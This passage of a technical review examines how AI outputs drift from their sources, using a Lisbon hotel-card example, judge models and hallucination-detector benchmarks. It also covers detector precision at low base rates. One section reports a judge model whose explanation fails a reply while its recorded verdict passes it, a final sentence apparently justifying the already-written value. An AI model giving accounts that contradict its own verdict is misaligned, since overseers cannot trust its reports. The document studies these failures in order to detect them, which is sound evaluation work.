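The guarantee covers the values in each row, but not the choice of rows. In the follow-up study, software delivery still failed on 26 turns, 22 of them because the model had chosen the wrong filter settings. Users then saw real flights that didn't match their request.

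Nor does direct delivery check the prose. The model still writes a sentence next to the table, and neither study's fidelity score covers it. In the company's system, the search gives the model only the number of results and the search settings. The model therefore has a source for "I found 48 flights", but not for "the cheapest leaves at 9:40". An invented departure time might look especially reliable beside a correct table. (Errors in prose written after a tool call are the subject of *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors.)

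One remedy is to bring back the placeholders of the 2015 system. The model could write "Here are {count} hotels in {city} for {nights} nights", and the application could fill in the values from the card. These values would always match the card, but if the card wrongly showed 2 nights, the sentence would too. If the model writes without placeholders, a program can extract each number, name and comparison and check it against the rows on the screen.

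On the Lisbon card, direct delivery would correct Ribeira's price, remove Mar and restore Norte, because all three come from the search result. It wouldn't fix the nights or the breakfast, because the model fills those in itself. They still have to be checked against the conversation.

### Text and charts

When a report combines text and charts, the order in which a system produces them affects how well they match. *EvidFuse* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common approaches. Some systems write the text first, so it makes claims about charts that don't exist yet. Others draw the charts first, but then it's often unclear which chart supports which claim, and the system can't request a new chart when the argument needs one.

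Their system pauses whenever the writer needs a chart. A second agent draws the chart from the data tables and captions it, and the writer continues with both in view. The same idea could help with the Lisbon reply. If the model produced the card first and wrote the sentence with the card in view, the two would be more likely to agree, though the sentence could also repeat the card's mistakes.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on 60 sets of data tables from public reports. Human and model graders mostly ranked it above three alternatives, but rankings don't show how often the text and charts conflicted. The consistency criterion also covers only whether the chart supports the text, so a report could pass even if its text omits the most important feature of its chart.

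*TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) scored research reports separately on how well each figure fitted the surrounding text and on whether each chart matched its cited sources. GPT-5.2 graded both from 0 to 100. The table shows five of the systems tested.

| System | Figure fits the text | Chart matches its sources |
|---|---|---|
| TVIR-Agent with Qwen3-Max | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| Manus 1.6 | 71.0 | 56.0 |
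| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.4 | 8.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with search | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking DeepSearch | 46.8 | 5.8 |

Perplexity's figures fitted their text better than Claude's, but its charts matched their sources far less often. As with the hotel card, two parts of an output can fit together even when one of them lacks a sound source. The score for fit also rewards relevance and smooth presentation, so it doesn't measure agreement alone. The researchers built TVIR-Agent themselves and designed it to keep the source of each chart's data, which may explain its high score for matching sources.

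### Data passed between steps

An agent may also convert data to prose and back before the user sees anything. *BatchDAG* (Walia, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about large collections of sales meetings. It splits each question into steps, such as a database query followed by an analysis of each meeting, and passes the results between steps as JSON rows. In an earlier version, a model summarised the results in prose, and later steps produced made-up data and lost the link between data and customers.

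Walia ran 12 questions in each format, JSON and prose. Answers averaged 10.9 unsupported claims with JSON, 27% fewer than the 14.9 with prose, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.107). The prose version also made more calls to the model, 39.5 per question compared with 25.4, which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

Walia's explanation is plausible. A JSON row can keep the identifier of the meeting it came from, while a summary may drop it, leaving later steps no way to check the claim. But even the better version had nearly 11 unsupported claims per answer, so passing data as JSON is not enough to keep the final prose grounded.

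### A judge's explanation and its verdict

Like the Lisbon reply, a judge's output often has two parts, an explanation in prose and a verdict in a field. Software usually reads only the verdict, so a conflict between the two can go unnoticed.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports such a conflict, which the researchers found in October 2026 while testing judges before an experiment. One criterion for medical conversations passes a reply only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. The researchers wrote a bad reply that consisted entirely of such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the reply asked follow-up questions and should therefore fail, but set `criteria_met` to true. Its explanation ended with the statement that the criterion was met, "meaning it fails the rubric requirement". GPT-6 Luna also passed the reply but returned only a score, so the cause of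 its error is unknown.

The negative wording probably contributed. The judge had to record the presence of questions as `false`, and it seems to have used "met" to mean that it had found the behaviour. A field called `asks_for_information` would avoid this, because `true` would simply mean that the reply asks for information. The application could then work out whether the reply passed.

The order of the fields may also have played a part. Han and Kim say the explanation comes before the verdict, but the verdict comes first in the output they print. If the model wrote the fields in that order, the explanation couldn't have influenced the verdict. The odd final sentence would then look like an attempt to justify a value the model had already written.

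This is a single case with an artificial reply, so it doesn't show how often judges contradict themselves. It still matters for checking groundedness, because a judge could explain that a value appears nowhere in the conversation and then record it as "grounded". An evaluator can look for this by showing a second model only the explanation, asking which verdict it supports, and comparing the answer with the recorded verdict.

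### Reasoning and the final answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can also conflict with the answer. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered the same question four times. Three of the answers mentioned New York City, but the reasoning behind them differed and included unsupported claims. A checker that compared only the answers would have found the model fairly consistent.

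Their method, RACE, first extracts the steps that lead to the answer, because reasoning often includes ideas that the model considers and then drops. It combines four scores, one of which measures how well the reasoning supports the answers:

S = (1/N) × Σ H(Aᵢ | Q, C), summed over N sampled answers,

where Q is the question, C the extracted reasoning and Aᵢ one of the answers. H is the average uncertainty of a language model at each token of the answer, given the question and the reasoning. If the reasoning leads clearly to the answers, S is low. A high value suggests that they don't follow from it.

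The score measures predictability, so faulty reasoning that leads confidently to a wrong answer would also get a low value. The other three scores cover some of this gap by comparing several lines of reasoning, measuring how much the answers vary, and checking how much of the original reasoning the extract leaves out. RACE is designed to detect false answers to factual questions and doesn't test whether a value came from a conversation.

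For a form, a direct comparison is simpler. If the conclusion in the model's reasoning is that the user now wants three nights, but the card has 2, a program can find the mismatch by extracting the concluded value and comparing it with the field. The program needs to extract the conclusion here too, because the original two nights may appear earlier in the reasoning.

### Which side to trust

Always trusting the prose, or always trusting the structured content, would have led to errors in these studies. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the right number of flights in its summary but left out the table, while Llama 4 Scout's sentence changed a date that was clearly stated in the data. The judge's output contained a correct explanation but the wrong verdict.

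When the model has written both the prose and the structured value, the evaluator should look the value up in the record of what currently holds. For the Lisbon stay, the record has three nights, so the card needs correcting. If the record is empty, neither version has support, and the evaluator should treat the value as invented. But if software copied the structured value straight from a tool, that value is the best evidence of what the tool returned, and the prose should change to match it.

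Copying one side over the other without checking the record can hide the error. If a program rewrote the Lisbon sentence to match the card, both would offer two nights. The user would see no sign that anything was wrong, and a later check for agreement would pass.

A developer can sometimes avoid the conflict by separating the two parts, as Anthropic did when it abandoned a Claude Code design that combined a plan with questions about it. This is hard to do in a hotel reply, because the user needs both the sentence and the options.

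The application should also settle any conflict before it acts. If the user reads "three nights" and replies "Yes, book Alta", the user has probably agreed to three nights, but the booking system will receive the 2 from the card. If the card also displays the 2, it is less clear what the user accepted. The conversation still supports three nights, so the application can correct the field, but it should show the corrected stay and ask the user to confirm it before booking.

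## How accurate the detectors are, and how their test sets mislead

Developers need to know how often a detector is wrong before they let it correct a field or block a booking. Researchers measure this on test sets, collections of outputs whose errors they already know. Natural errors are fairly rare and slow to label, so many test sets contain planted errors, which researchers make by changing a correct output or the evidence behind it. They can plant as many errors as they need and know where each one is, but a detector may learn to recognise traces of the planting, which real conversations don't contain.

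### Errors in the prose after a tool call

*ToolHACE* covers the step where a model has received a tool's result and writes an answer for the user. Its 48,741 examples fall into five classes, illustrated here with the Lisbon search:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The answer is faithful to the tool result and complete | "Alta costs 120 euros a night" |
| Answer mismatch | The answer contradicts the result | "Ribeira costs 104 euros" |
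| Overgeneration | The answer adds something the result doesn't support | "Alta has a rooftop bar" |
| Undergeneration | The answer omits something the user asked for | A list of all the hotels without Norte |
| Missing tool | The answer offers or claims an action that no available tool can perform | "I can ask the hotel to hold a room", with only a search tool |

For a missing-tool error, the detector needs the list of available tools as well as the result.

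The researchers started with existing tool-calling conversations and produced errors in three ways:

1. A language model edits a correct example, for instance by adding an unsupported sentence to the answer.
2. A program edits the tool result and leaves the answer alone. In one example, a tool converts a printing colour to red, green and blue values of 184, 147 and 115, and the answer repeats them. If the program changes the result to 95, 72 and 54, the answer becomes a mismatch. If it deletes the red and blue values, the 184 and 115 in the answer lose their support. (For missing-tool errors, a small model adds a sentence about a tool from another conversation.)
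3. Four small models write new answers to 2,500 of the conversations, and judges look for errors that occur naturally.

Every example has a single class, so the dataset contains nothing like the Lisbon reply, with several kinds of fault at once.

Ten people reviewed 500 examples and agreed with 97% of the labels for correct answers and omissions, but only 90% of the missing-tool labels. They were confirming existing labels, which is easier than finding errors from scratch. The researchers had kept only test examples that at least two of three judge models confirmed. This filter removes bad labels, but it may also remove the cases models find hardest.

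### Noticing an error and locating it

*ToolHACE* scores detectors at two levels. The response-level score measures whether a detector recognises that an answer contains an error, and the span-level score measures whether it marks the right words. A marked span counts only if

overlap / combined length ≥ 0.75,

where the combined length covers everything in either the detector's span or the reference span. Suppose the reference marks "104" as the error and the detector marks "104 euros". The overlap is three characters and the combined length is nine, so the ratio is 0.33. The detector found the wrong price but gets a miss and a false alarm.

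The table shows F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the error types that have spans. The response-level average also includes correct answers.

| Detector | Training data | Span level | Response level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None for this task | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None for this task | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| Kimi 2.6 | None for this task | 67.8 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Planted errors in other tool-calling data | 47.3 | 56.0 |
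| Qwen3.5-2B | RAGTruth, errors in answers based on supplied text | 44.3 | 72.0 |
| ModernBERT-large | PsiloQA, errors in general question answering | 4.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | *ToolHACE* | 79.0 | 95.4 |

No detector trained only on other data scored above 47.3 at the span level. But the one trained on RAGTruth beat all three large models at the response level, so a ranking can reverse depending on the level used. The researchers calculated span scores only for faulty answers whose error type the detector had identified correctly, so a detector can wrongly flag sound answers without lowering its span score.

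The paper's results table doesn't support its claim that span scores fell sharply when the large models saw worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4o gained 0.3 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 0.7 and GPT-5.4-mini lost 2.0. The only large change was in GPT-5.4-mini's response-level score, which fell from 64.5 to 55.3.

Some of the gap between the large models and the trained detector may come from the large models' prompt, which defines missing-tool errors more broadly than the dataset does. The prompt includes invented facts, which the dataset would class as overgeneration. It also includes unrequested offers in general, even though some correct answers in the dataset contain offers that a tool supports. A large model that followed the prompt would therefore lose points, while the trained detector learned the dataset's definition from 37,135 examples.

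Span scores also depend heavily on where people draw the boundaries of an error. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) gives an example in which the same prediction scores between 0.27 and 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, names or whole sentences. The paper also compares one human annotator's spans with the majority view of the others on 154 texts. The average F1 was 0.29 for exact boundaries but 0.65 for shared characters, so a detector that fails to match exact boundaries may be no worse than a person. An evaluator of structured content can avoid the problem by judging each field, since the schema fixes where a value begins and ends.

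### Shortcuts in planted errors

In the first version of *ToolHACE*, 99% of the missing-tool examples ended with a question beginning "Would you like". A detector could have identified the class from those three words without looking at the tools. It could also have used answer length to identify two other classes. Overgenerated answers were longer than correct ones because the researchers had added material, and undergenerated answers were shorter because something was missing.

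The researchers repaired the first shortcut by rewording the endings of the missing-tool examples. They then added the same kinds of offer to correct examples and extended the tool lists so that the assistant could do what it offered. They repaired the second shortcut by turning faulty answers into correct examples, keeping the answer unchanged and editing its context. For an overgenerated answer, they added the missing support to the tool result. For an undergenerated one, they trimmed the request and the result until the answer was complete.

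The twins are a good model for other test sets because a detector can't infer the label from the answer alone. The Lisbon card could have a twin in which the search result lists Mar at 130 euros. The same option would then be grounded, and a detector would have to read the search result to tell the two cases apart.

An evaluator can look for remaining shortcuts by training a simple classifier on the outputs with the conversations removed. Whether a value is grounded depends on the conversation, so this classifier should do little better than guessing. If it does much better, the test set contains clues that a detector could use, though the detector may not use them. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026), a classifier found real traces of synthetic origin in training data, but a follow-up experiment found no measurable sign that models relied on them. An evaluator can find out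 whether a detector relies on such clues by training one detector on the original data and another on the repaired data, then comparing them. *ToolHACE* reports scores only for the repaired version, so the effect of its shortcuts is unknown.

### Planted and natural errors compared

The *ToolHACE* researchers compared the mix of planted errors in their test set with the mix in natural answers from the small models:

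| Error type | Natural | Planted | Planted minus natural, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergeneration | 32.7% | 22.2% | −10.5 |
| Overgeneration | 29.8% | 35.0% | +5.2 |
| Missing tool | 23.3% | 32.2% | +8.9 |
| Answer mismatch | 14.2% | 10.6% | −3.6 |

They consider the two distributions closely aligned. About 14 in every 100 planted errors would have to change type to match the distribution of natural errors, and the gap is largest for omissions. A detector that catches half of all omissions and 90% of other errors would catch 81% of the planted errors but only 77% of the natural ones.

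But the missing-tool row is hard to interpret. The judges who labelled the natural answers saw the question, the tool result and the answer, but not the list of available tools, so they couldn't have known which offers the assistant could fulfil. Their instructions also defined the class as facts that the tool result doesn't support. The 23.3% therefore probably includes many errors that count as overgeneration in the planted set. Even if the shares matched exactly, that wouldn't show that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones of the same type, and the paper doesn't report separate scores for the two.

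Belikova and Rykov describe a middle way, in which researchers set up conditions that make errors likely and let the model produce them, as Usman did with forms that the model couldn't complete from the input.

### Planted errors in the work of agents

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* introduces HaluCheck, a benchmark in English and Chinese that includes trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. A language model plants an error by changing one turn and then adjusting the later turns to fit. The error may be in the agent's plan, its tool call or its reading of a result. In one altered trajectory, a database returns an author's ID as 5, and the agent reports it as 8.

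Fourteen models judged a balanced set of clean and faulty trajectories. A correct verdict earned 1 point and "uncertain" earned 0.5, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5.4 had the best accuracy in English, at 72.36%. In Chinese, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 64.55%, and no other model exceeded 55%.

Some of the low Chinese scores may be due to faulty labels. People who checked a sample of the planted errors rated 92% of the English ones valid, but only 84% of the Chinese ones. If a planted error was invalid, a judge that correctly accepted the text would be marked wrong.

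False alarms probably explain more. On a balanced set with few "uncertain" verdicts,

accuracy ≈ (share of errors caught + share of clean cases passed) / 2.

On average, the models caught 84% of misread results, 82% of tool-call errors and 73% of planning errors. If a judge catches 80% of all errors and has an accuracy of 72%, it must wrongly flag 36% of the clean trajectories.

The judges also had to name the first faulty turn. The best scores were 76.16% in English and 68.07% in Chinese, but these cover only the faulty trajectories that the judge had flagged. If a judge flags 80% of faulty trajectories and finds the right turn in 76% of those, it locates the error in 61% of all faulty trajectories. A poor judge can also score well on this measure. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the best Chinese score for finding the turn, yet its overall accuracy in Chinese was 46.05%, worse than guessing.

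To test whether these results carry over to natural errors, the researchers ran the same judge models on 693 English trajectories from another dataset. A judge's accuracy on planted errors hardly predicted its accuracy on natural ones, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation for recall, the share of errors caught, was 0.87, and the researchers conclude that HaluCheck is a useful substitute for natural data. The recall result supports that conclusion less than it seems to, because a judge that flags nearly everything will have high recall on both sets. F1, which also penalises false alarms, had a correlation of 0.69. These results suggest that planted errors can be used to rank judges roughly, but not to estimate how accurate a judge will be in use.

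Two small models trained on HaluCheck's planted errors both improved on the benchmark, but the gains only partly carried over to outside tests. There, the models improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and on agent trajectories.

### Simulated users who invent

A simulated user is a language model playing a part from a written goal, and it can invent details too. Suppose the goal in a Lisbon test doesn't mention guests, but the simulated user answers "There are two of us" when the assistant asks. If the assistant then books for two, the value comes from the conversation, but a grader that compares the booking with the written goal would still count it as the assistant's invention. The right response is to discard or repair the test conversation.

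Estimates of how often simulated users make mistakes vary widely. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), annotators found errors by the simulated user in 40% of retail conversations, 47% of airline conversations and 16% of telecom conversations. The text lists critical errors, which make the task impossible, in 12%, 13% and 6% of conversations respectively, although a table caption lists none in telecom. These figures include every kind of mistake, not only inventions. Annotators for *τ-Knowledge* (2026) found critical errors, which include made-up details for verifying a customer's identity, in only 4 of 194 conversations.

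*AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports errors per reply, not per conversation, and reviewers judged 4 of 312 replies (1.3%) to be wrong. If errors were independent, a conversation with ten replies would have a 12% chance of containing at least one error.

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, used a judge to look for invention specifically. The judge received the original request, the list of the user's preferences and the whole conversation, but assessed only the user's turns. Its instructions listed three kinds of invention:

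- The user claims that someone performed an action when nobody did.
- The user claims that nobody performed an action when someone did.
- The user makes a request or complaint unrelated to any preference on the list.

The judge found inventions in 11% of conversations when Phi-4, a fairly small model, played the user freely. It found none when GPT-5 did.

The researchers also built a constrained simulator that can reveal only preferences from its list. If the assistant asks about anything else, the simulator tells it to use its best judgement. The judge found no inventions with this version, whichever model ran it.

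Dutta and colleagues don't report checking the judge against human labels. The judge's instructions cover only claims about actions, requests and complaints, so it might miss an invented detail such as "There are two of us". The zero for GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that it never made up a detail. The zero for the constrained simulator is easier to believe because its design leaves little room for invention.

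*MultiVerse* (2026) similarly uses a simulated user that has a list of hidden details, answers direct questions from that list and declines to answer others. The simulated user may also correct a wrong value the assistant states. Every reply should trace back to the list, so an evaluator can check the simulated user in much the same way as the assistant.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 values, of which 20 are invented, and a detector catches 90% of the invented values and wrongly flags 5% of the grounded ones.

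| | Invented | Grounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Passed | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags are right, or 27%. The detector isn't especially bad. There are 49 times as many grounded values as invented ones, so even a small false-alarm rate produces more wrong flags than right ones. In general,

precision = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of values that are invented (the base rate), h the share of invented values that the detector catches, and f the share of grounded values that it wrongly flags. On a test set where half the values are invented, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. To reach a precision of 90% at the real base rate of 2%, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2%.

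*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) concludes that h and f can carry over from one setting to another, but precision can't. h and f carry over only if the errors and grounded values in the new setting resemble those in the test.

The problem gets worse when an application acts on whole cards. The Lisbon card has ten values. If each value independently has a 6.7% chance of being flagged, half of all such cards will have at least one flag, although only 18% will contain an invented value. An application that blocked every flagged card would block too many to be usable.

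Real detectors show the same pattern. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on errors planted in reviews of scientific papers, then tested them on 1,161 authentic reviews, in which annotators had found 20 genuine errors. The best detector caught all 20, which suggests that training on planted errors can work. But it also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without errors, or about 252 false alarms, so only 7% of its flags were right. On planted errors, 96% of the flags from a version of the same detector were right.

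*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models detect made-up references in papers. GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the bad references but wrongly flagged 41.1% of the good ones. If 2% of references were bad, only 4% of its flags would be right. Claude Opus 4.7 caught more of the bad references and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the good ones, but at the same 2% rate, still only about 11% of its flags would be right.

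*HalluDetect* (2025) tested three detectors against human labels on replies from a legal chatbot. Two general detectors caught at least 97% of the hallucinations, but only 28% and 31% of their flags were correct. They often flagged suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks, such as that a doctor should have given the correct medicine. A third detector, built to filter these out, was correct in 55% of its flags but caught only 81% of the hallucinations. A detector for option lists would also tend to wrongly flag suggestions such as "Take the train to Sintra".

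### What an evaluation should report

Kim and colleagues found that the top-ranked checker depended on whether they counted a real paper cited with wrong details as a hallucination. An evaluator should therefore publish the list of permitted derivations and the judge's full prompt, and confirm that the prompt matches the labels. *ToolHACE* defines a missing tool in different ways, which would be hard to notice if the paper didn't include its prompts.

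At least two people should label a sample independently, without seeing the planned label or the detector's verdict. The evaluator should report their agreement for each type of error, since an average can hide a category on which people disagree. Labels from existing datasets need this check too. When students relabelled data for VISTA, they rejected about a quarter of the original turn labels.

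**False alarms on human-written outputs.** Evaluators should run the detector on outputs that people have written or corrected, and report how many of the good values it flags. The judge in *CONFETTI* accepted only 83.1% of such values. If all the rejections were mistakes, its false-alarm rate was 16.9%, and a judge with that rate would flag about 166 of the 980 grounded values in the example above.

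This measurement also makes it possible to correct the raw count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula from medical screening. Written for flags, it is

π = (r − f) / (h − f),

where r is the share of all values that the detector flagged. With 67 flags in 1,000, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which recovers the 20 invented values. The formula corrects the total without identifying which flags are right.

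The estimate is also very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f. If f were 4% instead of 5%, the same 67 flags would give an estimate of 31 invented values, and if it were 6%, only 8. An error in h, the share of inventions the detector catches, matters much less, since even an h of 70% would raise the estimate to just 26. When inventions are rare, most human checking should therefore go into grounded values, to measure f precisely.

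The example's estimate of 2% invented values is incomplete without an interval. If people have checked 1,800 grounded and 200 invented values to measure f and h, the method that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% interval of roughly 0% to 4%. With 10,000 values in the example instead of 1,000 and the same flag rate, the interval narrows to about 0.7% to 3.3%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that a judge may make different errors on the outputs of different models, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that one set of error rates applies to all of them. When two models are nearly tied, a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

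**Results by error type.** The evaluator should report results separately for invented, contradicted, outdated and missing values, because a single score depends on how many of each the test set contains. For detectors that mark spans in prose, the evaluator should also state the rule for deciding when a marked span matches a labelled one.

**Natural and planted errors.** Planted errors help to test rare error types and to find out what a detector misses. Estimating the base rate and the precision users will experience requires a random sample of real conversations. The sample should include outputs the detector passed, because checking only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but no misses. In the worked example, a reviewer who read all 67 flags would not see the two invented values among the 933 outputs that passed.
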